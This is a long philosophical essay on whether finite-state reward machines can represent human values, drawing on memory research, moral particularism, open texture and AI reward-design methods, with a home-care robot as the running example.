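A better reason to doubt that duties need a stack is that people often don't want them resumed in reverse order. After the tea, the robot should return to whichever duty is most urgent. If each of five duties is either open or finished, a machine that ignores the order of interruptions needs only $2^5 = 32$ states to record which are open. Order does matter when one duty is a step within another. A robot that opens a gate, a door and a cabinet to fetch medicine should close them in reverse on its way out, but a flat has a limited number of doors, so a finite machine can still track the order.

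### The order of events in a life

Some philosophers think that order matters on a much larger scale. Velleman asks us to imagine a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins happily and ends in misery. The two contain equal sums of momentary well-being, yet he expects most people to think the improving life is better. He claims only that this judgement is reasonable, and that treating a life's value as just the sum of its moments would rule it out from the start.

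A preference for improvement requires little memory. Suppose well-being in each third of a life is 1, 2 or 3, and add a bonus of 0.5 for every rise and a penalty of 0.5 for every fall. The lives 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 both sum to 6, but the first now scores 7 and the second 5. The machine only has to store the previous level, which takes four states, one for each level plus a starting state.

Richard Kraut, in a later chapter with the same title, defends the opposing view that we should judge a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad. He allows narrative to count only when it affects our experience. A machine with one state can implement this view by giving each year's well-being as that year's reward, because the undiscounted return is the sum of the rewards. The machine needs to keep a running total only if the designer asks it to wait until the end and then give a reward of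 1 for a life that was good on balance and 0 for one that was not. It would then need infinitely many states, unless the length of the life is limited, because the balance could grow without limit.

Velleman also makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can compute a life's value from the amounts of well-being in it and their order, without the meaning of the events. A politician's years of struggle might end in election or in a lottery win. Both could make him equally happy from then on, but only the election would show that the struggle had been worthwhile. A reward machine can easily capture part of this, because its labels can distinguish "elected" from "won the lottery" and one state can record that he has struggled.

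Redemption is harder to capture. In another of Velleman's examples, ten unhappy years of marriage either lead to a happier marriage with the same person or end in divorce and a happy second marriage. The days may be equally good and bad in both cases, but he thinks the early years detract less from the life if they become the foundation of later happiness. A reward machine cannot change a reward it has already given, although it could add a correction later. To cancel the penalty for the bad years exactly, it would need to have kept count of them.

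Velleman would probably reject that accounting. He denies that someone who reads about a happy childhood in the first chapters of a biography thinks of its subject as "fifteen years to the good". If it matters that the troubled years led somewhere, but not how many there were, a few states may be enough for any given story. His view therefore gives little support to the argument from unlimited totals. It is a bigger problem for the finite list of labels, because a designer cannot list in advance every way one event might redeem another.

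### Rough balance and forgiveness

Unlimited memory is still needed even if people want only a rough balance in their dealings with each other, as seems true of most friendships. Suppose the equal-turns rule is changed so that an evening earns 1 whenever neither resident is more than five turns ahead. If A has chosen $i$ times in a row, where $i$ is at least 6, then $i - 5$ turns for B bring the lead down to five and earn 1. After any longer run for A, the same number of turns for B leaves the lead above five and earns 0. So there are still infinitely many history classes, and the machine must still detect when an unacceptable lead has come back within range.

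A finite machine becomes possible if the residents stop distinguishing between large leads, or if old turns cease to count. The details of forgiveness make a surprising difference to its size. If the residents wipe the slate clean every 30 evenings, the machine has to know only how many turns have passed since the last reset and who is ahead by how much, which takes at most

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + 30 = 465$$

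states. If instead each turn expires separately after 30 evenings, the machine has to know which turn will drop out next. One that simply stores the last 29 turns has 1,073,741,823 states, counting the shorter sequences at the start, although a designer could merge some of them. By comparison, the whiteboard that never forgets has at most 2,191 possible leads after three years.

"People forgive with time" is a good objection to the claim that fairness needs infinitely many states, but a practical machine might still need many. The objection also doesn't apply to every obligation. Few people would agree that a tenant should no longer owe last spring's unpaid rent because the landlord's resentment has faded.

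### Judging by peak and end

Experiments on memory give a more specific reason to doubt that people keep totals. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students film clips, some pleasant, such as penguins diving, and some unpleasant. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long. The students rated their feelings continuously as they watched and then gave an overall rating. For pleasant clips, the overall rating averaged about 50 out of 100 for the short versions and 53 for the long ones, not a significant difference. Longer unpleasant clips did get somewhat worse ratings, but only because the students' displeasure had grown as they watched. In a second study, 96 students ranked the clips afterwards, and length mattered even less to those who hadn't been warned about the ranking.

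Fredrickson and Kahneman also describe studies of physical pain. In one, 101 patients had colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The worst pain and the pain in the last few minutes predicted how bad patients thought the examination had been, but its length did not. In an experiment, people held one hand in cold water for 60 seconds and the other for 90, with the water slightly warmer in the last 30 seconds. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more.

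A finite machine can easily compute an evaluation that depends only on the peak and the end. If discomfort is a whole number from 0 to 10, the machine's state can store the highest number so far, and its output can be the average of that and the latest number. Eleven states are enough for an episode of any length. In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, people judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The machine's outputs give the same ranking, with 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter, but total discomfort gives the opposite ranking, with 19 for the longer and 15 for the shorter.

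Later evidence supports duration neglect but is less clear about what rule people use instead. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found that the peak and end of an episode had a correlation of 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, while duration had essentially no effect. But the average over the whole episode predicted evaluations about as well. An exact average, the sum divided by the number of moments, can take infinitely many values, so no finite machine can compute it for episodes of every length. Scharbert and colleagues (2025) report that, outside the laboratory, some studies found an effect of only the peak or only the end, and others found that neither had an effect once they controlled for the average. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people do not add up their feelings over time, but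 do not establish that people use a rule as simple as the eleven-state machine.

How people judge an episode also differs from what they value. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) set out the principle that adding pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse. People who prefer the longer trial violate this principle, but it is far from clear that they reject it. Fredrickson and Kahneman found that their subjects knew how long the episodes had lasted but gave the length little weight. They describe this as a matter of attention and suggest that people might correct it if someone drew their attention to time. If a resident gives the same rating to a robot that left her on the floor for ten minutes and one that left her for an hour, the family should not conclude that the extra 50 minutes were harmless.

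Many institutions keep exact totals because memory and attention are unreliable. Courts measure prison sentences by length rather than by how bad prisoners remember them being, and banks record exactly how much a borrower has repaid. These practices are better evidence for the argument from unlimited history than anyone's feelings about music, because people set them up deliberately and correct the totals when they are wrong.

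Every loan and account book so far has been finite. But if a debt grew too large for the page, the bank would continue it on another page and the borrower would still owe the full sum. The rule that people should repay what they owe has no maximum, even though people will only ever need to apply it to a limited range of debts. The argument has to assume that people's values extend to debts of any size. A defender of reward machines can reject that assumption and still accept the rule for every debt that could arise.

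## Whether finite people must have finite-state values

A defender of reward machines has a more general reply, which does not depend on how large anyone's debts will be. A person is a physical system with finitely many distinguishable states, and her values exist only in her. Some finite automaton therefore gives every value judgement she would, including those about debts, turns and interrupted duties.

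The history-class test turns this argument into a short proof. If her brain has $N$ distinguishable states, two histories that leave it in the same state belong to the same class. There are therefore at most $N$ classes, and a machine with $N$ states is enough. The event labels have to record everything that affects her, including chance events in her brain, but a finite list of labels can do this if she is as finite as the argument assumes.

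The computer scientist Marvin Minsky made the classical version of this point in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967). A deterministic computer with fixed memory and no new input must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. *Nets with circles and finite-state machines* (2002) credits a chapter by Minsky with establishing that neural networks with loops are equivalent to finite automata.

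The reasoning also covers a neural reward model, a network trained to score an agent's behaviour, if it has fixed precision and reads a fixed length of input. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a machine whose state is the text it can currently see. With a vocabulary of $T$ symbols and a window of $K$, the machine has $T + T^2 + \cdots + T^K$ states, so two symbols and a window of three give $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the paper estimates about $10^{9632}$ possible transitions between states. A reward model with the same window would need at most one score for each state.

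Some neural networks can do less than a small reward machine. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) study an idealised transformer with fixed precision and no information about the position of each symbol. They prove that it can recognise only what an automaton can recognise without returning to a state it has left. The home-care robot's machine returns to its ordinary state at every all-clear, so no single transformer of this type can tell whether an alarm is still open for histories of every length. A large enough one can do so for histories up to any fixed length.

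### A machine that exists but that nobody can find

A memory of $n$ bits can be in up to $2^n$ states. Three hundred bits, which can store about 37 characters of text, have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Minsky considers a computer with a million two-state parts. Its number of states has about 300,000 digits, and he warns that arguments based mainly on finiteness "may not carry a great deal of significance".

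A huge number of states is not an obstacle in itself. A phone has more states than anyone could list, but its programmers don't have to list them, because a comparatively short program determines how each state leads to the next. The finite-person argument implies that a machine exists, but not that a short program for it does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) draws a similar distinction for neural networks. If a network has $N$ possible internal states, there are $2^N$ sets of those states, and each set counts as a property the network might have. Someone could list all these properties in principle, but the list may be longer than any feasible scientific description.

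Learning poses the same problem. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) consider a speaker who chooses each word using probabilities that depend on the last $k$ words. In one of their ordinary sentences, the second word, "people", requires the seventeenth to be "are", so $k$ must be at least 15. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the speaker would have to learn $1{,}000^{15} = 10^{45}$ probabilities. Even if the speaker learned patterns of grammatical categories instead, with only four possible categories at each point, there would be $4^{15}$, or about $10^9$, to learn. A childhood lasts about $10^8$ seconds, so the child would have to learn ten a second.

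A family that taught a robot case by case would be in a similar position. At one correction a minute, day and night, covering all 72,559,411 sequences of up to ten of the false-alarm rule's six labels would take 138 years. Most of those sequences would never occur. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that if only about $b$ words can sensibly follow any given context, the number of realistic sequences of length $K$ is around $Tb^{K-1}$. If two of the six labels were plausible at each step, that would leave $6 \times 2^9 = 3{,}072$ sequences of length ten, or just over two days of corrections. But the family would save that time by skipping unlikely sequences, and an emergency may be one of them. The eight-state machine avoids this problem because it applies the same rule to common and rare sequences. Someone still has to find that machine, and knowing that the family's brains are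 finite doesn't help them find it.

A working neural reward model also doesn't guarantee a reward machine that people can inspect. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that a fixed-precision recurrent network, which updates $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each at every step, is equivalent to an automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. For 256 numbers of 16 bits, that is about $10^{1233}$ states. The paper also proves that for some tasks the smallest automaton is doubly exponentially larger than a transformer for the same task. Even checking whether a transformer accepts any input can take doubly exponential time, under standard assumptions. These are worst cases, and a reward model for a flat might be much easier to translate, but finiteness alone is no reason to expect that.

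### Memory outside the head

The finite-person argument also assumes that a person's judgements depend on the past only through her brain, but they often depend on documents too, and sometimes on what other people remember. A landlord deciding whether a tenant still owes rent checks the rent book, and may have forgotten every payment in it. A resident may accept that she made a promise because her daughter says she did, and a court may hold her to a contract that neither party remembers.

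Alan Turing's original 1937 account of computation already had this form. He described a person with finitely many states of mind who works with pencil and paper (He and Wu, 2026, *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*). Suppose the robot records in a notebook how many cups it owes. To add one, it raises the last digit by one, unless that digit is 9, in which case it writes 0 and does the same to the next digit on the left. The same instructions work for three digits or thirty. An automaton that kept the total in its own state would need 1,000 states for totals up to 999, and ten times as many for each extra digit.

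He and Wu tested whether a neural network could learn a rule independent of the size of its memory in this way. They built the memory and trained only the network that operates it. The network never receives its position in the memory, only whether a lookup finds a match and what was stored there. After training on strings of at most five symbols, the machines could reverse a string of a million symbols without error once He and Wu enlarged the memory, with no further training. A transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols perfectly performed at chance by length 50.

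A person together with all her records is still a finite system, because the world's supply of paper is finite. But the resulting automaton describes a household, a bank or a legal system, and its size depends on how much paper they use for records. A designer who fixes the number of states in advance also fixes the largest debt that the automaton can count, while the bank sets no such limit.

### A rule with a memory limit, or only the limit

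Linguists have argued for decades about whether limited behaviour can come from an unlimited rule. In *The language faculty that wasn't*, Christiansen and Chater (2015) compare "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" with "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away". The two sentences mean roughly the same, but people can make little sense of the second. Experiments have found that people read sentences like the second aloud as if they were lists of random words, have trouble memorising them and judge them ungrammatical. Such sentences almost never occur in speech.

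Miller and Chomsky nevertheless describe the grammar as unbounded and attribute the failures to memory. They compare a speaker to someone who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly but cannot do many sums in her head. A calculator that stores the rules of arithmetic but has room only for small sums behaves just like one built to do only those sums, until someone gives them both more memory. The first then does larger sums without further instruction, while the second needs a new design. Miller and Chomsky argue that only a device of the first kind can explain how people improve when they have memory aids. Linguists call the stored rules competence and the limited behaviour performance.

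"Equal turns, however many" could be competence in this sense. Suppose A believes that she and B have had equal turns after 40 evenings, but the whiteboard shows 23 turns for her and 17 for B. If she says at once that B should choose for the next six evenings, she is applying a rule to numbers nobody has taught her about. She also treats her earlier belief as a mistake, and a finite machine that copied her unaided judgements would make the same mistake.

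But her sense of fairness might instead be a set of habits, such as taking alternate turns and complaining when someone gets far ahead. Then there may be no fact about what she values after 10,000 turns, and using the whiteboard would mean learning a new practice instead of getting help with an old one. Christiansen (1994) argues similarly about language in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*. Linguists base their grammars on speakers' judgements, but when speakers judge a deeply nested sentence ungrammatical, they attribute that judgement to performance. Christiansen objects that linguists cannot decide which judgements to discard without relying on the theory those judgements are supposed to support. He also rejects the argument that better performance with pen and paper reveals an unlimited competence.

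Christiansen and Chater add that the same type of nested sentence is harder in some languages than in others, that some languages seem to lack such structures altogether, and that people with more education understand complex ones better. This variation would be hard to explain if everyone had the same unlimited grammar and a similar memory, so they conclude that people acquire a limited skill through experience. Watumull, Hauser and colleagues (2014) defend unbounded grammar in *On recursion*. They argue that recursion is a property of the function that generates sentences, in the mathematical sense of Gödel and Turing, and that critics have wrongly taken it for a claim about how deeply people can embed clauses. The argument has since spread to language models. In *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, Katzir (2023) responds to a claim that these models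 refute Chomsky's approach.

Christiansen's objection also applies to values. Anyone who treats A's complaint at three turns to one as evidence of her values, but dismisses her shrug at 23 to 17 as forgetfulness, needs an independent reason for the distinction. One possible test is whether she corrects herself when she sees the record. A borrower who has lost track of a payment will usually accept that she owes it, but someone who has miscounted a neighbour's lifts to hospital probably won't feel that she made an error. By this test, debts seem to follow an unlimited rule that people apply with limited memory, while gratitude seems to be a value that is itself limited. These are guesses about how people would react, but experiments could check them, and could apply the same test to people who ignore how long a painful episode lasted.

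### What a person would endorse with more memory

The whiteboard test suggests that a person's values may be what she would endorse with more time and memory, rather than what her brain produces now. An automaton that copies her brain would lose count where she does and stop giving answers when she dies. Few people would want a robot to treat these failures as limits on what they value.

It is harder to say what she would endorse in cases she has never considered. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, nothing they have done shows that they meant plus rather than quus. Likewise, nothing A has done over 40 evenings rules out a version of fairness that stops requiring equality after 10,000 evenings.

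He and Wu answer that it depends on what the person attends to when she applies the rule. Suppose A checks fairness by marking her turns and B's in two columns, then crossing out one mark from each until a column is empty. At each step she only has to see whether each column has a mark left, and the possible answers are the same however long the columns are. Small cases therefore use every instruction she has, and the same instructions determine what she does in large cases. If she attends to the total itself, large totals are new to her, and her past behaviour doesn't determine how she would treat them. He and Wu found that training could produce the wrong kind of rule. Some of their machines, trained on binary sums of up to ten symbols, added correctly within that range but made mistakes on longer sums. Training on sums of up to twenty symbols almost eliminated the problem.

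This is a good answer for arithmetic, where it is clear what the extended rule should be. Values are less straightforward, because more memory might change what A cares about. If she could recall every evening perfectly, she might become stricter about small imbalances, or she might find the scheme petty and give it up. There may be several equally reasonable ways to idealise her, each leading to different values.

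Even an idealised A has a finite amount of memory, so a finite automaton can match her judgements. But if she would keep to equal turns however much memory she had, no single automaton can match her at every memory size. The finite-person argument therefore refutes the claim that no finite machine could reproduce the judgements a person makes in her own head during her lifetime. It does not identify the machine's states, put a usefully small bound on their number, or give a designer any reason to think that a family could teach the machine to a robot.

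## Contexts that nobody listed in advance

Even with a perfect memory, a reward machine cannot respond to something it has no label for. Suppose the resident's grandchild presses the alarm button for fun while the robot watches. The labelling function returns "alarm", the machine moves to its emergency state, and the robot receives +0.8 for walking in on the resident while she is dressing. The robot's camera recorded the prank, but the designer's list has no label for pranks. The "false alarm" label doesn't help, because it applies only after someone has established that nothing is wrong.

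Extra states cannot solve this problem. If two series of events in the flat produce the same sequence of labels, any machine that reads only labels gives the same rewards for both, even if it has a counter, a stack or a record of every label. More memory helps a machine distinguish only histories whose labels differ, so it cannot help to tell a prank from a fall when both appear as "alarm".

The mistake can be much worse than an embarrassing entry. Suppose the robot can give chest compressions, which earn +10 in the emergency state, but the resident has signed a document asking not to be revived if her heart stops. The right reward may now be −10, but the machine still gives +10. A designer who thinks of this can add the label "refusal signed" and double the number of states to four, so that the machine's state records the refusal. But the resident may have signed under pressure from her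 son, or torn the document up last week, or collapsed because she choked on a grape, a case she didn't have in mind when she signed. Each of these cases needs another label, and the objection is that nobody can list them all before the robot starts work.

A reward machine that outputs reward functions instead of numbers can respond to features of the environment state that have no label. But someone still has to write those functions, and will leave out any feature they don't think of.

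A designer could instead use raw sensor readings as labels. A camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different images, a finite number with about 2.4 million digits. If every image had its own label, the labels would capture every visible difference. But the automaton would then have to recognise falls, faces and pranks, with transitions for more images than anyone could write down. A sufficient list of labels therefore exists only in principle, like an automaton that copies a person's brain, and the objection is about lists that people can actually write.

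### Reasons that reverse

Moral particularists doubt that morality depends on principles. The best known, Jonathan Dancy, defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or neither. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss the particularists' leading example, enjoyment. Someone's enjoyment of an act is normally a reason to do it, but if they would be enjoying cruelty, the enjoyment counts against the act.

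Holism alone is not a problem for reward machines, which are designed to give the same act different rewards in different circumstances. Dancy's terms can be used to write one. Offensiveness is a "defeater", because being funny does not make an offensive remark any better. A receptive listener is an "enabler", because without one the humour is no reason to speak. An unduly sombre mood is an "intensifier". A robot could receive a reward of 1 for a funny remark to a receptive listener, 2 if the mood is too sombre, and 0 if the remark is offensive or the listener is unreceptive. These four yes-or-no features give 16 possible labels, and the machine needs only one state.

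Holton illustrates the same point with a compost heap. Alkaline material helps a heap that is too acidic and harms one that is already alkaline, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that no finite set of principles governs compost. Particularists therefore also need to show that infinitely many considerations can matter. Holton adds that their worry would still have force if the range of possible actions were merely too large to survey, and this claim is more relevant to a designer.

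Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that did match morality would be "cosmic accidents". An accidental match that gave the right reward every time would be good enough for a designer, but she would have no reason to trust the machine in cases she had not checked, including every unlisted context.

The length of the list depends on which features could matter. If any feature could be a reason in some context, even the colour of the curtains, the designer has no principled way to shorten the list. Some particularists answer that certain features are reasons by default. Pain, for instance, is bad unless something explains why it is not. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that all but the most modest versions of the distinction between default and other reasons are either implausible or fail to solve the problem.

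Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, by contrast, think people could not reliably judge new cases unless there were a finite number of reasons, with a finite number of enablers and defeaters that work in regular ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If they are right, a sufficient list exists, although people may use it without being able to write it down. Some critics reply that moral wisdom is a skill that can fail in completely new circumstances. That would weaken the case for a finite list, but it would also mean the robot does not have to succeed where wise people fail.

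### Rules and words that run out

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes a kind person's knowledge as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and compares it to perception. One might instead explain the person's judgements as deductions from a general principle and a plain fact, such as "help people who have fallen" and "she has fallen". This explanation would suit a reward machine, which could store the principle while the labelling function supplied the fact.

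McDowell thinks no reasonably adult moral outlook can be reduced to a code of principles. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong to a person, and not necessarily because she has changed her mind. This can happen when considerations combine. Kindness usually means attending to people's feelings, but sometimes somebody else's right is what matters, even though respecting it will upset the person in front of you. McDowell sees no limit to how such considerations can combine, so a kind person also needs a sense of fairness and every other virtue.

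McDowell presents this as what an unprejudiced person would find plausible, and he does not prove it. He supports it with Wittgenstein's example of a learner who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 but continues with 1004 and 1008, which makes the same point as Kripke's "quus". McDowell concludes that we should not assume every rational practice must be guided by a principle that can be stated. But "add 2" is a rule that a machine can follow, so the argument removes one reason to expect a moral code without showing that there isn't one. The comparison with perception is also inconclusive, because people can simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar consists of rules.

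Even a complete list of contexts would be written in words, whose meanings don't cover every case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have an "open texture", meaning that there could be cases where neither past usage nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example of a cat that later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Our use of "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a strange cat or a new species. Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that this happens because we cannot foresee every situation in which we might have to apply a word.

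Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which a more accurate definition can remedy. If it is unclear how far into the bedroom counts as an "entry", the designer can choose 30 centimetres. But that definition doesn't settle whether a robot has entered if it stays in the corridor and sends in a drone the size of a fly.

Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture can appear when something people took for granted stops being true. The word "mother" caused little difficulty while the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the baby and raised it. Similarly, a designer who uses the label "asked" to separate a welcome entry from an intrusion assumes that the resident knows whom she is inviting. If she has dementia and calls the robot in because she believes it is her husband, it is unclear whether she has asked.

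People can deal with such cases once they arise, by deciding how to use the old word or coining new ones such as "gestational mother". So open texture is a stronger argument against a list fixed in advance than against one that people keep revising. But the robot's labelling function must return a label at every step, even before people have revised the list. Where usage doesn't determine the label, whoever wrote or trained the function has in effect chosen it.

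H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into legal philosophy, and Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* describes how Waismann and Wittgenstein influenced his theory. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart says that law must mostly refer to classes of people, acts, things and circumstances, and so depends on a widespread ability to recognise particular cases as members of those classes. A reward machine depends on its labelling function for the same kind of recognition.

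A rule can also fail when recognition is easy. A rule that bans vehicles from a park leaves it unclear whether a skateboard is a vehicle, and a better definition of "vehicle" would settle that. A better definition would not help with an ambulance that comes for an injured person, because an ambulance is clearly a vehicle and the rule has no exception for emergencies.

### Default rules and "that's it"

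One way to handle exceptions is with default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, uses a formal version by the philosopher John Horty, in which each rule leads from a morally relevant fact to an obligation and a ranking settles conflicts. The robot's rules might look like this:

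| Rule | Fact | Obligation | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none needed | stay out unless asked | none |
| 2 | the alarm has sounded | go in | rule 1 |
| 3 | a child pressed the button as a prank | stay out unless asked | rule 2 |
| 4 | the child is hurt in the bedroom | go in | rules 1 and 3 |

Rule 3 is an exception to an exception, and rule 4 is an exception to rule 3. Three facts make eight combinations, so a reward machine can apply the whole table if it has a label for each fact. The same holds for any finite set of ranked default rules over a finite set of facts. Holism and exceptions are therefore compatible with a finite machine, but every fact in the second column still needs a label.

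Their practical advantage is that someone can add rule 4 without rewriting the other three. Dargasz's agent learns rules this way. It delivers packages across a bridge, and people sometimes fall into the water below. At first it may not have learned that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, so it continues its delivery. A "moral judge", who might be a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells it that it had a reason to stop, and it adds the rule. This correction comes after the failure, when the person may have drowned, and it works only if the agent can already detect that someone is in the water.

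Holton proposes building the missing condition into the principle. "If this is a killing, you shouldn't do it" is false as it stands, because killing in self-defence may be permissible. Holton changes it to "if this is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it", where "that's it" means that no further true principle and set of facts overrides the ones in the argument. If the killing is in self-defence, "that's it" is false and the principle does not apply. Each correct moral verdict can then follow by strict logic from a true principle and the facts.

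This does less for a reward machine than it first seems, because of the order of two quantifiers. Let $X$ be a finite set of true moral principles and $y$ a moral verdict. Holton rejects the first of these claims and accepts the second:

$$\exists X\, \forall y:\ X \text{ settles } y \qquad\qquad \forall y\, \exists X:\ X \text{ settles } y$$

The first claim is that a single finite set settles every case. The second is only that each case has some finite set that settles it, which may differ from case to case. A designer needs the first claim to be true because she has to choose one machine before she knows which cases will arise.

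Holton accepts that principles of this kind are better for justifying a verdict than for discovering it, since we can never be sure which set to start with. But a robot has to discover what to do, so it would need a label for "nothing else is relevant", which no sensor can detect. In practice, a reward machine treats the absence of any listed exception as proof that no exception applies. The two-state machine does this every time it rewards an entry after an alarm, and if the list is incomplete, its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake.

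The clause is easier to check in small worlds. Holton imagines someone who wants to talk to the most influential person at a party and must know that the list of guests is complete. A host who has a guest list and keeps the door closed can know that. Similarly, a family can list every context that matters for a robot that only waters plants, but can hardly do so for one that looks after a person.

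### Longer lists and better labels

Engineers have several ways to reduce the work of listing contexts. The planner in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* starts with a finite set of contexts and a map that assigns one of them to each state of the environment. For a taxi, the contexts are urban transit, self-driving and rough terrain. In urban transit, a quick journey comes first, then comfort, then roads suited to autonomous driving, while on rough terrain comfort comes first.

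The planner finds the best policy for each context as if the whole world were in that context, then uses the map to join the policies. The combined policy can send the taxi round in circles, so the planner looks for states from which the taxi can never reach its destination and recalculates the policies for lower-priority contexts.

The researchers tested this in simulations of a taxi, a warehouse robot and an underwater robot. With the correct map, the planner reached its goal in every trial. When it had to infer the map from ten expert journeys, by working out which contexts would explain the expert's actions in each state, it reached the goal in 97.2% of trials underwater and 96.4% in the warehouse, but only 62.8% with the taxi, where results varied widely. The paper attributes the failures to wrongly assigned contexts, so a bad map can greatly lower the success rate even when the list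 of contexts is complete. The method could not have discovered a fourth context, such as a passenger having a heart attack.

First-order reward machines make each label more general. An ordinary label refers to a particular event, such as "the plumber is in the bedroom". A first-order label can quantify over objects:

$$\exists x\, \big(\text{Stranger}(x) \wedge \text{InBedroom}(x)\big)$$

The formula "a stranger is in the bedroom" is true for any stranger, including one who did not exist when the designer wrote the machine. With ten possible visitors and five rooms, separate labels for who is where would require 50 events, while the formula requires two predicates. This solves the problem of unlisted people and things, but the list of predicates is still fixed, and "stranger" can be hard to apply correctly, as with a burglar in a nurse's uniform.

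Labels also have to connect to what the robot sees. Li, Klassen and colleagues, in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), use correctly labelled recordings to train a classifier to recognise basic facts, such as whether a robot is holding a red block. A person then writes a reward machine that combines those facts, and the robot uses the classifier to calculate its own rewards as it practises. The robot also learns to estimate how close it is to making each fact true or false, which guides it towards facts that rarely come about by chance. With only 350 labelled recordings, a simulated robot arm learned behaviours that appeared in none of them.

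A robot can therefore handle new combinations of known facts without new labels. If it can recognise "on the floor" and "in the bathroom", it can respond to a fall in the bathroom even if its training included no such fall. But Li and colleagues predefine the set of facts, and no combination of "floor", "bathroom" and "alarm" means "she has refused treatment". Since the robot learns from its own classifier, it has no independent reward to reveal a systematic mistake.

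Foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, can list the contexts. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) give such a model a description of a task and a picture of the environment. The model produces the automaton, code for the labelling functions, and a plain-language instruction for each of the automaton's states. A second model criticises the result over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct it.

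In a game similar to Minecraft, an agent with such a machine learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the same agent without one made minimal progress. Agents could also complete a new task without further training if its steps resembled ones they had practised. When various models wrote machines for 1,000 tasks, the larger models were more reliable, although another language model graded the results. These tasks had clear goals, so they do not show whether a model would include a signed refusal or a child's prank. It might well, since people have written about both. A model trained on thousands of accounts of home care could probably write a longer list of contexts than any designer.

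A foundation model could also revise the machine whenever something unexpected happened. This would answer the objection about fixed lists, but no single reward machine would contain the resident's values. The model would determine when the current machine was inadequate and what should replace it.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, list features that affect how far to trust each moral theory, instead of listing the situations themselves. Their agent starts with a credence in each theory, and these credences sum to 1. For each possible act, it multiplies each credence by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the context, and then rescales the results. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory based on rules. It has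 too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so the utilitarian assessment of saving the insulin gets a factor of 0.1. For that act, the credence in utilitarianism becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.4} \approx 0.13,$$

and the credence in the other theory rises to 0.87.

One of Szabo and Modgil's features is novelty, which lowers credence in rules in situations the rules weren't written for, as with the ambulance in the park. A reward machine could use a similar label, "unfamiliar", to enter a state in which the robot is rewarded only for calling a person. This is a sensible precaution, but the detector has to recognise the right kind of unfamiliarity. It might react to a new sofa, which doesn't matter, and miss a signed refusal in a drawer because the room looks the same as always. Szabo and Modgil acknowledge that their list of features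 is not exhaustive, and they stipulate the numbers in their examples.

Szabo and Modgil's method can also choose an act that every theory ranks lower. In a second version of the hospital case, both theories rank the insulin higher, with scores of 1 and 4 against 0 and 3 for the patient. Because the credences differ between the two acts, the insulin's weighted score is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.2$ and the patient's is $0.13 \times 0 + 0.87 \times 3 \approx 2.61$. Szabo and Modgil accept this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Families who expect the robot at least to respect unanimous advice may be less willing to accept it.

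### Who decides what is a real emergency

All these problems would disappear if the label were "real emergency" instead of "alarm". A prank is not a real emergency, and a death that the resident has chosen not to delay may not be one either, so the two-state machine would need no further labels. But the labelling function would have to determine whether the resident's safety now justified going in, which is the value judgement that the machine was supposed to capture. The automaton would only store the answer until the all-clear.

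If labels can mean anything, capturing human values is trivial. A labelling function could return "right" or "wrong" at each step, and a machine with one state could reward the first with +1 and the second with −1. Any claim that reward machines capture human values therefore needs to restrict what the labels may mean. Particularists already have a suitable restriction, which is to allow only descriptive labels. Cullity defines the weakest version of their claim about principles as the view that no finite list of *descriptive* conditions leads to the correct moral verdict.

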